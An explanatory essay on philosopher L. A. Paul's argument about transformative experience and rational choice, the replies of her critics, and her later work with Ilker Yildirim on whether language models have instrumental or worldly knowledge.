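# L. A. Paul on transformative experience and what language models know

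## Paul's career and the argument of Transformative Experience

L. A. Paul is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Yale University, best known for the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. The book is about choices such as whether to have a child, join the army or move to a very different country. People facing these choices cannot know beforehand what the new life will be like, and living it will change what they care about. Paul argues that nobody can make these choices rationally in the usual way, by picturing the possible futures and picking the one that looks best. Since 2023 Paul has also written about what large language models (LLMs) know. LLMs are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word.

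Paul took a degree in biology and chemistry at Antioch College in 1990, according to her curriculum vitae. She told Tim Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (2025), that she dropped both of the philosophy classes she tried as an undergraduate. She then met the philosopher Quentin Smith through a job driving visiting speakers from the airport, and he became her teacher. For a master's degree by correspondence, she offered three philosophers $250 each to answer her letters about their books. All three agreed, and only one took the money. She completed her doctorate at Princeton in 1999, supervised by David Lewis. Lewis had developed the leading account of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different, and Paul's papers from those years use counterfactuals to analyse causation. She continued to work in metaphysics at the University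 of Arizona and then at the University of North Carolina, mostly on causation, time and the make-up of objects. In December 2016 she lectured on AI and the self to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences at the Vatican. She has been professor of philosophy and cognitive science at Yale since 2018, and sits on the university's task force on AI. Her next book is provisionally titled *Replacing yourself*, and her *CV & Bio* page lists its subjects as self-construction, transformative experience, humility and "fear of mental corruption".

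Paul's work on transformative experience began with the birth of her first child. She had tried to decide rationally whether to become a parent, by thinking about what it would be like, and she told Ferriss that none of the guides she read answered her questions. After the birth she understood why, and noticed that philosophers in her tradition had not written about it. A working paper called "What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting" grew into the book. Some of its ideas were older. Lewis had written about what only experience can teach, and in 2006 Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described big decisions as turning the chooser into a different person. Villiger (2024), in the survey *Transformative Experience*, credits Paul with connecting these two ideas and seeing that together they create a new puzzle about choice.

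### Expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the results are uncertain. Its central rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. To find it, list the outcomes an option might lead to, give each one a value (its utility, *u*) and a probability (*p*), multiply the two, and add up the results:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a woman values her current job at 50 on some private scale and has an offer of another job in a different city. She thinks the new job has a 70% chance of going well, which she would value at 80, and a 30% chance of going badly, which she would value at 10. The expected utility of moving is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59. That is more than 50, so she should move.

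Nobody chooses a job with this much precision, and Paul's article *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) uses a more relaxed standard meant for ordinary people. It allows rough values, gaps in knowledge and some mistaken beliefs, but a choice can still fail the standard if it rests on an irrational belief. Paul borrows an example from the decision theorist Paul Weirich, in which a traveller takes the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. Taking the train maximises expected utility given that belief, but the choice is still irrational because the belief is. So a person cannot meet the standard by making up a number and calculating correctly from it.

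### The argument, step by step

Paul starts by describing how people in affluent Western societies make large personal decisions. They think about what each possible life would be like for them to live, and compare. Writers of guides for prospective parents, for example, tell readers to picture themselves in five or ten years and ask whether they would be happy as a mother or father and whether a baby would make life more meaningful. These readers are trying to estimate what Paul calls subjective value, which is the value to a person of living through an outcome, including what it is like. It is broader than pleasure, since it also covers the beliefs, emotions and desires that go into a rich experience, as Bykvist (2015) points out in a review of *Transformative Experience*. People estimate it through a kind of mental simulation, imagining that they are living the outcome and seeing how they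 respond. Paul thinks people have to run this simulation themselves for the choice to be authentically theirs.

Paul next argues that people cannot simulate some outcomes, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She has learned all the physics and neuroscience of light, eyes and brains. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson built the case to attack physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and philosophers still argue about what kind of knowledge Mary gains. Paul takes no side in that dispute. She concludes only that Mary could not have had this knowledge without the experience.

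Paul then draws out a consequence for choice. Before Mary leaves the room, she does not know whether red will delight her or frighten her. Even if she somehow knew that it would frighten her, she would not know how intense the fright would be. She therefore cannot know how good or bad it will be for her to see red, and if she is deciding whether to open the door on that basis, she has nothing to go on. (Jackson's Mary, with her complete science, might be able to predict her own reactions from her brain states. Paul takes this ability away from her, since no real chooser has it.)

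Paul claims that a person who has never had a child is in Mary's position. They have never gone through pregnancy, birth and the care of a newborn, or felt the attachment to their own child that comes with it, and these experiences are unlike any others. Babysitting teaches practical skills, such as how to hold a bottle, but not what having a child is like. Other parents can describe their own lives, but Paul doesn't think this is enough, and cites Lewis's remark about Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. Lewis had never tasted it, and said that no lesson, however thorough, would tell him what it was like. Hearing that it resembles Marmite would help him only if he had tasted Marmite. Paul finds it hard to believe that anyone would accept this about a spread but deny it about a first child.

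The argument is most open to objection at this step. Nothing in Mary's room resembles red, whereas most childless adults have been exhausted, loved somebody, and looked after someone who depended on them. Paul partly concedes the point in the book's Afterword, where, according to Bykvist, she allows that perhaps only some features of an experience matter to its value. If so, a person could judge parenthood at least roughly by the features they have already experienced elsewhere.

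Suppose, though, that the step holds. What happens to the formula? Say that a man values his childless life at 50, and gives even odds to parenthood going well or badly. The expected utility of having a child is then 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*, where *x* and *y* are what the good and bad versions would be worth to him. If *x* is 100 and *y* is 20, the total is 60 and he should have the child. If *x* is only 70, it is 45 and he should not. Paul's claim is that nothing he knows supports one pair of numbers over the other. A rough value would be enough for her relaxed standard, but he does not have a rough value either. He may write down a figure that later turns out to be about right, and in Paul's view that would be luck. (Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, would have him assign probabilities to the preferences he might come to have.)

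Decision theorists have rules for people who are badly informed. One, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad; another, maximax, is to choose the option whose best outcome is best. A cautious diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest can use maximin to choose the plain steak over the strangely flavoured seafood. These rules don't require probabilities, but they do require values, which the diner has from eating steak and bad fish before. Someone choosing between marmalade and a first taste of Vegemite cannot get those values by listing "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" as outcomes, because these descriptions don't specify how delicious or how disgusting it would taste.

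So the ordinary way of choosing fails by its own standard, whether people decide for or against an experience. A couple who decide against children because they imagine being unhappy make the same mistake as a couple who decide to have them because they imagine the joy. Neither couple knows, when they choose, what parenthood would be like for them.

Paul also considers whether people could get values from statistics instead of imagination. If parents mostly ended up better off than they would have been without children, a person could decide to have a child for that reason, but the surveys she cites do not show this. In one analysis, no group of parents, whether divided by income, sex, education or other characteristics, reported better emotional well-being than people without children. Paul acknowledges that other results were mixed. Her main objection is to what relying on the statistics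 would involve. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one purely because childless people do better in the data. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally's own feelings play no part in a decision about her own life. In Paul's view, prospective parents must either ignore what they want or fail to decide rationally.

### Two kinds of change

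Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something, typically what the experience is like, that they could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences, values or sense of who they are. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) defines a transformative experience, in the strict sense, as one that does both.

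Either kind of change can occur alone, and is then easier to deal with. Tasting Vegemite is epistemically transformative but almost never changes anyone's life. People who have not tried it cannot say how much they would like it, but little depends on whether they try it, and if they do, they will judge it by the same tastes they had before.

Derek Parfit invented a character who faces personal change without much mystery about the experience, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* also discusses. A young Russian with socialist ideals is due to inherit a fortune from his aristocratic family, and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. He can presumably imagine quite well the rich conservative he might become. His difficulty is deciding whether that person's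 wishes should count for anything now, which is hard, but he can at least compare the two sets of preferences.

When the two kinds of change come together, he can no longer do even that. Paul thinks the new knowledge often causes the new preferences, because finding out what the experience is like changes what a person cares about. Before the experience, the person doesn't know what it will be like, so they can predict neither its value nor the standards by which they will judge it. In the book Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" for this reason.

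The book opens with the vampire case, which shows what this is like for the person choosing. In the version from Paul's 2014 blog post for Oxford University Press, *Vampires and life decisions*, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. Vampires are strong, immortal and well dressed, and they drink the blood of humanely farmed animals, which minimizes moral objections. The person's friends, who used to have similar interests and views, have all accepted. They love it and say they cannot explain it to a mere human.

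Unlike Mary's case, the vampire example includes friends who have already changed and who all say they are glad to be vampires. They have the experience that the human lacks, but they are reporting how well vampire life satisfies the preferences of vampires. Perhaps becoming a vampire simply makes people glad to be vampires, in which case the friends would say the same thing whether or not the change was good for the humans they used to be. The human's own assessment is no better, because the human does not know what vampire life is like. Paul asks which assessment should decide the matter, and nothing in the example settles it.

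Paul described the difficulty to Ferriss in decision-theoretic terms, as a failure of what she calls act-state independence. She uses the phrase loosely, for the assumption that performing an act doesn't change the person who evaluates it. The assumption is safe for a new flavour of ice cream, and "I liked it" is a useful verdict because the person who tastes it has the same preferences as the person who ordered it. If the ice cream changed people's tastes as they ate it, their liking it afterwards would be a poor reason to order it.

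Parenthood shows that people do face choices of this kind. Paul says that she would not exchange her children for anything, but that if she had conceived a month later she would have loved that child just as much. She remarked that this is "awfully like the testimony that you get from vampires". For years she got up at four in the morning to write before her children woke. As a graduate student she could hardly get up before noon, and she would have denied that she could ever want such a life. Contented parents like her are good evidence that parenthood tends to produce contented parents, but much weaker evidence that someone who finds that life alien should enter it. Paul concedes in the 2015 article that not every parent changes this much, but people cannot find out whether they will until they have had the child.

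### What Paul does not claim

In *Transformative Choice*, a reply to critics, Paul (2015) restates the thesis that people who have never been parents cannot rationally choose parenthood if they choose on the basis of what they think it would be like. This is narrower than a 2017 headline on the news site Quartz, which said that, according to a philosopher, our biggest decisions can never be rational. Paul's thesis does not cover somebody who has a child because the family needs an heir or more hands on the farm, or somebody who decides on moral grounds. A person can rationally refuse to become a vampire because vampirism is wrong, or refuse to fight because the war is unjust. Bykvist notes that Paul concedes all this and sets such reasons aside to study choices where people care about subjective value.

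The concession is limited because most people care about several things at once. In a choice as large as parenthood, Paul thinks the unknown part could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Someone who wants to pass on their genes knows what that is worth to them, but not whether it would outweigh what living as a parent turns out to be like. The known part can also outweigh the unknown. If the Australian tourist board paid visitors a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could sensibly take the money without knowing how Vegemite tastes.

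Paul criticises how people explain their choice about having children afterwards. She does not say that either choice is right or wrong, or that people should be unhappy with what they chose. She thinks parents are rationalising when they read that children tend to lower life satisfaction and say they always knew they would be exceptions. So are childless people who say they always knew they would have hated being parents. Her argument also implies that if people who cannot have a child grieve over the happiness they expected one to bring, their grief is not rational. She accepts this uncomfortable consequence, but adds that the grief is not wrong or blameworthy.

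### Choosing to find out

The trouble comes from people trying to value an experience they cannot yet imagine, so Paul proposes a different question. Those thinking about parenthood should ask whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become, rather than how good it would be. In passages of the book that The Marginalian's *The Vampire Problem* (2017) reproduces, she says the best response is to "choose based on whether we want to discover who we'll become".

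Paul calls what such a choice offers revelation. As Villiger explains the proposal, revelation has a value of its own whether the experience turns out well or badly, so it might repair the calculation. People cannot say in advance how good vampire life is, but they may well be able to say how much they want to find out, and they can weigh that against the life they have. Paul regards it as equally rational to decline if they are attached to their present lives and do not want to learn what the other one is like.

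In the Précis, Paul also suggests giving up the idea that people are master planners of their futures. In many cases, what they make of an experience and the kind of person they become in response may matter more than how much pleasure or pain it contains. Hardship can have value on this view, but it does not follow that people should seek out every upheaval. Ferriss raised the worry that anyone who values transformation for itself will always be biased towards choosing it. In reply, Paul mentioned the philosopher Paul Sagar, who became quadriplegic after a climbing accident. The accident was clearly transformative, but he would not have chosen it.

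Paul calls this her "unpopular solution" and told Ferriss that she does not much like it but has found nothing better. She added that choosing for the sake of discovery makes sense only when a person has enough evidence that the new life is very likely to be at least pretty good, and she thinks ordinary evidence can often show this. The condition is sensible, but it is difficult to reconcile with the 2015 article, in which she argued that a prospective parent could not determine the value of parenthood with any accuracy. A person who knows that parenthood will very probably be at least pretty good for them already knows something about its value, and might be able to put a rough number into the formula after all.

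## Objections to the argument, Paul's replies and the experiments

### Putting probabilities on an unknown value

Pettigrew argues in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015) that even a person who has no idea what an experience will be like can put numbers into the expected-utility formula. In his first example, he has never eaten Vegemite, and somebody offers him a bet on a coin toss. He wins a piece of toast with Vegemite if the coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. He knows the odds and how much he would mind losing the pound, but he doesn't know what the toast is worth to him.

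Someone who doesn't know how a coin will land can list the possibilities and give each one a probability. Pettigrew does the same for his own tastes, so that "heads" splits into "heads, and I turn out to like Vegemite" and "heads, and I turn out to hate it", with a number for how much. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the different sets of values he might turn out to have, and S for a way the coin might land. The expected utility of an act A is then

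EU(A) = Σ p(S and uᵢ, if A) × uᵢ(A and S)

where the sum runs over every combination of S and uᵢ.

The same method works for parenthood. Suppose a woman thinks being a parent has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −5. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, so if she values staying childless at 3, she should have the child. Paul's complaint was that nothing a childless person knows supports one set of numbers over another. Pettigrew answers that the possible values are only numbers, so the woman can list them without knowing what any of them would feel like. Which value is hers is a factual question that she can collect evidence about. Her evidence has to be fairly good, because if the chance of the better outcome is 53% instead of 60%, the expected utility falls to 2.95 and she should stay childless.

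Paul replies that this evidence can only be about other people. Someone who has never been a parent has no record of how she responds to parenthood, so she must base her probabilities on statistics about how others responded. Paul thinks people also want to choose authentically, by consulting their own preferences from their own point of view. She compares choosing based on statistics to obeying a moral code without having made it one's own.

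Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. Suppose he reads a survey in which 70% of a large random sample placed a high value on being a parent and 30% placed a low value on it. With no other evidence, he might take his own chance of valuing it highly to be 70%. If he then learned that everyone in the sample had very different tastes from his in every other part of life, he would stop relying on that figure. Someone who was only deferring to the majority would have no reason to do that. He uses the survey to find out about himself, and the values in his calculation are still his own, although he is unsure what they are.

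Pettigrew has the stronger argument in this exchange. People take up exercise because of studies on strangers, and nobody thinks this makes the decision less theirs. But the people in his survey are already parents, and they rate parenthood by the values they have now. This is a bigger problem for him than the worry about authenticity.

### Testimony and data

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, object to Paul's step from "she doesn't know what it would be like" to "she can't judge what it would be worth to her". They argue that knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing its value. Mary may prefer sugar to salt while her prison guard prefers salt, so two people can have the same taste experience and value it differently. People can also know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Those who have never spent a year in solitary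 confinement know that it would be bad for them.

They imagine a funfair near Mary's prison with an attraction called the Mystery Closet, where visitors have an experience that almost nobody has had before. It is free, and the thousands who have tried it all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in there, but it would plainly be rational for her to go in. If reports are split, she can split her probabilities the same way. For example, half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. She can also watch how people behave, just as anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. And she can reason from similar experiences. If very salty food has always revolted her, and she reads that Vegemite is very salty, she can guess whether she will like it. A childless kindergarten teacher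 who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, has some grounds for a guess about parenthood.

Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that she agrees with them about the closet and the durian. She thinks the problem arises where people differ widely in how they value the outcome, as parents do. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such cases are hard, but deny that the novelty of the experience makes them hard. They argue that when Mary wonders whether red will delight or frighten her, she is unsure which of several experiences she will have, and decision theory is designed for that kind of uncertainty. When the evidence about parents is thin or contradictory, someone deciding whether to have a child faces the same difficulty as anyone who must decide on bad data.

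They also object that the argument covers too much. If somebody asks Mary on a date, there is a small chance that saying yes will one day make her a parent. If she can put no value on being a parent, she cannot calculate whether to go. In a 2017 question session with Reddit users, published as *I am philosopher L.A. Paul, working on transformative experience, rationality and authenticity* (2023), Paul said that whether an experience is transformative depends on what the person has been through before and on how the decision problem divides up the outcomes. An experience that adds only a little to what someone knows is not transformative in the sense she cares about. This answers the objection for the durian but not for the date, because parenthood is transformative in her full sense and she thinks its unknown value could be large enough to outweigh everything else.

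Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, goes further and denies that she could not have known what parenthood would be like. She had at times felt like a parent to her sister, who is seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend with a new baby and loved that baby herself. Her own child brought a new kind of joy, but she had known that would happen, and loving the child felt much as she had imagined. She suspects that her case is not unusual, and warns parents who were astonished by their feelings not to assume that everyone is. She agrees that nobody knows beforehand whether they will have an easy pregnancy or postpartum depression, but someone who has been depressed before may know a good deal about what postpartum depression would be like.

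Harman's report counts against the claim that nobody can know, though one person's report cannot show how common such knowledge is, and Paul could say that Harman only thinks she knew. Paul has argued elsewhere that watching a graphic film about Vietnam does not teach someone what it was like to fight there. But Harman had better evidence than a film, since much of it was her own love for a particular child.

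Harman also sees a problem with testimony that doesn't show up in Dougherty and colleagues' closet example. A parent may rightly be glad to have had her child even if her life would have gone better without one, because she loves this child and cannot wish the child away. A person who grew up deaf may likewise be glad to be who they are, but that doesn't settle whether a cure in infancy would have been better for them. So "I'm glad I did it" is weak evidence that the choice was good for the person who made it. Harman thinks people should still listen to parents but ask what their judgement rests on, because a parent who describes what is good and bad in her days tells them more than one who says she wouldn't change a thing.

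The psychologist Paul Bloom, who had earlier debated L. A. Paul in the online magazine Slate, used a dialogue with a vampire to argue for listening to experts. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) concedes that expert advice "solves the value gap problem" because it gives people information about values that they can't get for themselves. But she denies that they should therefore pick whatever the experts say will make them happiest. Suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards, and experts predict that you would be too. That is no reason to have one, because the operation produces the patients' contentment, just as the bite may produce the vampires' enthusiasm.

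The lobotomy example works partly because outsiders can see what the patient has lost, which is the kind of observation that Dougherty and colleagues recommend. Parenthood is a harder case because outsiders see both gains and losses in parents. More important than the example is a concession Paul makes. In the 2015 article, ignorance of what parenthood is like was enough to block a rational choice. By 2019 she allows that other people can supply the missing value, so her argument has to rest mainly on the change in preferences.

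### Whether valuing an experience requires knowing it

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, asks what Paul means by subjective value. He finds two answers in her book, which he had already reviewed with Orri Stefánsson, and thinks that neither gives her what she needs.

On one reading, an experience has subjective value for someone if they care about it because of how it feels. Then a person can know whether vampire life would have value for them by knowing whether they would like how it feels, even if they don't know how it feels. They may well be unsure whether they would like it, or how much, but they can assign probabilities to the possibilities, as Pettigrew does. On the other reading, the feel of an experience has value in itself, whether or not the person responds to it. Paul sometimes writes this way, as when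 she says that the value of tasting durian depends partly on how intense the taste is. Bykvist doubts that anyone judges lives like this, or even wine, since the best wine isn't the one with the most acid, sugar and tannin.

Bykvist makes a related objection to Paul's own solution, which is to choose according to whether one wants the discovery. This seems right for durian, since someone who is curious and has nothing else at stake can take a bite. But "I joined the war because I wanted to know how it felt to fight" sounds frivolous, given that people will die and the war may be unjust. Bykvist also notes that people who try durian out of curiosity want to know how it tastes, not how it feels to have that knowledge. If discovery were valuable because of how it feels, that feeling would have to matter to them.

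Paul replies that she never meant to set moral considerations aside, but that in many large personal choices they don't settle the matter. She describes a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would give him sight. He could watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would lose much of the skill in getting around that he has built up over a lifetime, and his new vision would not replace it. No moral rule determines which life he should choose. He wants to know what each would be like so that he can understand what he is giving up, and Paul rejects Bykvist's suggestion that this is "texture fetishism". She adds that people learn how to value things by experiencing them. Reading a picture book to a toddler is different when the toddler is your own, and until you have felt that attachment, you can't know how you will respond to having given up a career for it.

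This explains well why the man wants to know, but it doesn't show that he must know before he can choose rationally, which is what Bykvist disputes. If a thousand people like him have had the operation and most of them came to regret it, he has a reason to refuse, even if he can picture little of what his life would be like afterwards. The claim that values are unknowable without the experience is also hard to reconcile with Paul's concession, in the same article, that expert advice fills the value gap. She could reply that experts can tell him which life he would rate higher but cannot help him understand the trade. Understanding would then be worth having when making a choice, but decision theorists' account of rationality would remain mostly unchanged.

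### Working towards a value

In Paul's vampire example the change is sudden, but many people change slowly and on purpose. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes this as aspiration, in which people work towards values that they do not yet fully grasp. Someone who wants to love opera, for instance, might go to performances for a year before hearing what devotees hear in them. They have a partial sense of the value at the start, and each step improves it and gives them a chance to stop, so they don't have to choose all at once between a known life and an unknown one.

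Paul's view of parenthood limits how far Callard's account of aspiration can answer her. She thinks a parent changes through attachment to an actual child, and nobody can practise that attachment before the child exists. A prospective parent can spend years around a sister or a friend's baby, as Harman did, but cannot try out having their own. Aspiration may describe the months after the birth better than the decision to have a child, since a new parent often has to grow into caring about things that bored them before. Callard's account seems to answer Paul for music and perhaps for a religious life, where people can start gradually and turn back, but it helps less where the change is sudden and permanent.

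### Weighing present and future selves

This leaves the problem of changing preferences. A person may know what they value now, and have a fair idea of what they would value afterwards, but still not know which set of values to use. Pettigrew's 2015 article offers a formula for this too. It adds up how much a person values an outcome at each moment of their life, giving each moment a weight. He developed the idea into a book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. In it, he says he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, including the one who decides and the one who lives with the result.

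Suppose a woman now values parenthood at 2 and childlessness at 6. If she has a child, she will value parenthood at 9. If she does not, she will still value childlessness at 6. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her present self and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to her future self.

Parenthood: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Childlessness: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

Parenthood is the better choice if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 6, which means *w* is less than 3/7, or about 43%. If she weighs the two selves equally, parenthood scores 5.5 and she should stay childless.

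Paul objects that people can't adequately predict how their outlook will change, which would mean that this woman isn't justified in using the 9. But she can estimate that number from what parents report, if Paul's concession about expert advice holds. She can't learn from a survey what *w* should be, because even if parents agreed perfectly about how much they value being parents, she would still have to decide how much a parent's opinion counts in a choice she is making now.

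The obvious rules for weighting a person's past, present and future selves give odd results. She might ignore her past and give each remaining year the same weight. If she is 30 and expects to live to 80, the year in which she decides counts for about a fiftieth of the total, so the rule strongly favours parenthood. But by the same rule a human should become a vampire, because an immortal vampire's years would vastly outnumber the human's. She might instead give more weight to selves who resemble her present one. A left-wing voter could then discount the opinions of the conservative she may become, and in the book Pettigrew argues that it is reasonable to favour similar selves in this way. But in an earlier article he wrote that "something has gone wrong" when somebody turns down adoption only because parents have different values from theirs. Such a person is being parochial about the values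 they happen to have. Asking what she wants to value doesn't help, because that changes as well. She may now be glad that she puts friends above family, but as a parent she would be glad of the reverse.

The formula's result also depends on how each self's utilities are scaled. Utilities represent a person's preferences only up to a choice of scale, so doubling all of the future parent's figures leaves that parent's preferences unchanged. But doubling turns the 9 into 18, and the formula then favours parenthood whenever *w* is below 3/4, so equal weights now favour having the child. To use the formula, she needs a way to put the two selves' utilities on a common scale.

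Paul doesn't offer a rule for the weights. In her 2019 replies she treats the choice as one about which self a person wants to be, and says that no one else, expert or not, should make it for them. A woman who stays childless, even though she would be happier as a parent, may be rejecting that future self without misunderstanding anything. This is plausible for parenthood, where either choice seems reasonable, but it gives little guidance to the people who need it, those torn between the two selves.

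### What experiments can add

Paul's argument matters most if people choose largely on what an outcome would be like to live through. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, challenge the premise that this plays the central role in how people decide. If they are right, her conclusion could still be true of people who choose in that way, but it would apply to fewer people.

In a 2024 *Synthese* paper, Paul and the psychologists Yoonseo Zoh and Molly Crockett discuss evaluability bias, the tendency to give more weight to the features of an option that are easier to evaluate. Someone deciding whether to move abroad can easily compare two salaries, but not what it would be like to live in each country. If they decide on salary, they may seem to care little about the experience, even though they cared but couldn't judge it. Such a bias would make it risky to infer from people's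 choices that subjective value is unimportant to them. It would not show that the value is impossible to know, since people also neglect things they could have found out with some effort.

The other paper, by Joan Ongchoco, Isaac Davis, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Paul, appeared in *Open Mind* the same year and sets out a computational framework for epistemically transformative experiences. A formal model can define precisely when an experience teaches something that the learner could not have got from earlier knowledge. That would help with the disagreement between Harman and Paul, who may be using different standards for knowing what parenthood is like. A model alone can't establish whether having a first child meets the standard, because that also depends on facts about people.

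The psychologists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman raise a different puzzle, which Paul discusses in her 2019 replies. People agonise over transformative decisions in life but enjoy imagining them, as readers of the vampire example tend to. In both cases they can't know how much they would value the outcomes, so this ignorance can't by itself explain the agony. McCoy and Ullman suggest that people agonise because they have to give up some of their possible lives for good without being able to see first how each would turn out. Paul finds this plausible and thinks researchers could test it.

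## What language models know, according to Paul and the critics

Much of Paul's work on choice concerns what people cannot learn from descriptions, such as how Vegemite tastes. LLMs have learned from almost nothing but descriptions, so in *From task structures to world models* (2023), Ilker Yildirim, a cognitive scientist at Yale, and Paul ask what LLMs know about how the world works, rather than about what experiences are like. They conclude that LLMs have "instrumental" knowledge, and think LLMs may also have a limited amount of "worldly" knowledge, the kind that people ordinarily have.

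### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Worldly knowledge depends on a world model, by which Yildirim and Paul mean a representation that preserves the causal and spatial structure of what it represents. An underground map preserves a little of this structure, because the stations come in the same order on the map as on the line. People seem to have a richer model of everyday physics. Asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, most people can imagine both and see that the box would topple off. Their answer is worldly knowledge because they grasp it using a model of how solid objects move.

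An LLM might reach the same answer in a different way. Its training text contains examples of many tasks. For instance, "TL;DR" usually comes before a summary, and a French sentence next to an English one is often a translation. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer which task is under way. After training, it can do the same with a user's request, so it can summarise or translate on demand. Yildirim and Paul credit a model with instrumental knowledge when it succeeds like this across a wide range of tasks, with answers that are mostly true and relevant.

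Instrumental knowledge is more than knowing a language. Mahowald and colleagues had argued that LLMs master the rules and patterns of language, but not the knowledge of the world that people need to use it. On that view, any abilities that suggest otherwise might come from fine-tuning, the later training on human dialogue. Yildirim and Paul doubt this, because fine-tuning leaves much of the original network unchanged, and models without it can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Still, instrumental knowledge may include very little about the world. A model could translate between two languages by learning how their words and phrases correspond, without representing anything the sentences describe.

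The definition of instrumental knowledge changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, a system has instrumental knowledge because of what it can do. The journal version, *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2024), defines it as knowledge "gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". The new definition explains the name. It is also narrower because it specifies how the system got its knowledge. A program with entirely hand-written rules could have instrumental knowledge under the first definition, if it could do enough, but not under the second.

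### The evidence in 2023

Yildirim and Paul asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the ball-and-box question ten times, and it answered correctly every time. They then asked whether it is easier to balance a sphere on a cube or a cube on a sphere. This is the same question in less common words, but GPT-4 got it wrong eight times out of ten. The new wording would not confuse someone who could picture the objects. GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases and fails for rare ones.

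By the preprint's definition, GPT-4 had instrumental knowledge that a ball on a box is easier to balance, since it gave that answer when asked. But it usually denied the same fact about spheres and cubes. A teacher would suspect a student who did this of having memorised the first answer. So instrumental knowledge, at least as the preprint defines it, requires much less than people usually mean by knowing something.

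Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model that only predicts text could learn about the objects the text describes through compression. The training text is too large for the network to memorise, so the network has to store the text's regularities in a shorter form. Similarly, someone with a million records of how long dropped balls took to land could keep the law of falling bodies instead and calculate any record they need. A network might likewise end up with a world model, a model of the things people write about. But there are many ways to compress the same data, and Yildirim and Paul admit that expecting a world model to result takes "a leap of faith".

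Their best evidence that it can happen comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues generated random legal games and trained a small language model on the lists of moves to predict legal next moves. They didn't give the model a board or the rules, yet they could work out what was on each of the 64 squares from the activity in its middle layers. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. The model had therefore recovered the state of the board and was using it to predict. Similarly, researchers at Meta trained a model to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and could then read the rough three-dimensional shape of the proteins from its activity.

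Othello is a very small world, however, and Yildirim and Paul give three reasons for caution about generalizing from it. The model had more than a million training examples for one board game, and nobody knows whether even the whole internet covers physics or geography as densely. Each Othello square also has its own symbol, whereas people describing a kitchen do not list the state of every object in it. Finally, a world model may take a lot of computation to run.

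The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. Abdou and colleagues compared how close pairs of colours were in language models' internal representations with how close they look to people. They found a correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match. Patel and Pavlick gave larger models, including GPT-3, a few examples from a single hue, such as red, after which the models did better than chance on the other colours. Yildirim and Paul expected the match to improve as models grew. But colour ought to be an easy case, since three numbers can specify a colour and people write about colours all the time. If models had recovered so little about colour, they had probably recovered less about how objects move or how rooms are laid out.

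Yildirim and Paul think that how much of a world model an LLM recovers should depend on a trade-off between the resources a world model requires and the demands of the task. A person needs only a rough picture of a slope to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but a finer one to predict its exact path. People planning a route through a maze seem to keep in mind only some of the walls. An LLM would similarly acquire as much of a world model as it needs to predict common kinds of text, and would make mistakes when a question needs more detail. People adjust this trade-off to their goals from moment to moment, but in an LLM it is implicit and hard to control. This is one reason Yildirim and Paul want engineers to build explicit world models into AI systems, partly for safety.

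### What later work adds

GPT-4's mistake about spheres and cubes is a poor guide to current models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading LLMs have matched or exceeded people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. The sphere-and-cube question has been public since 2023, so a model that answers it correctly today may have been trained on the answer.

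Better answers do not show whether a model uses a world model to reach them. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can succeed on a test because its training text contained similar items, or because superficial patterns correlate with the right answers. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, a framework for testing basic concepts, is an attempt to address one of these problems by separating what a model knows about the world from what it knows about which words occur together.

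Researchers can also look inside the models, as Li and colleagues did. But a network may contain information without using it. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that LLMs contain "literal world models" of space and time. Marcus accepted their results in *muddles about models* but not their conclusion, because activity that correlates with places need not be a causal model of them. A better test is to change the information in the network and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

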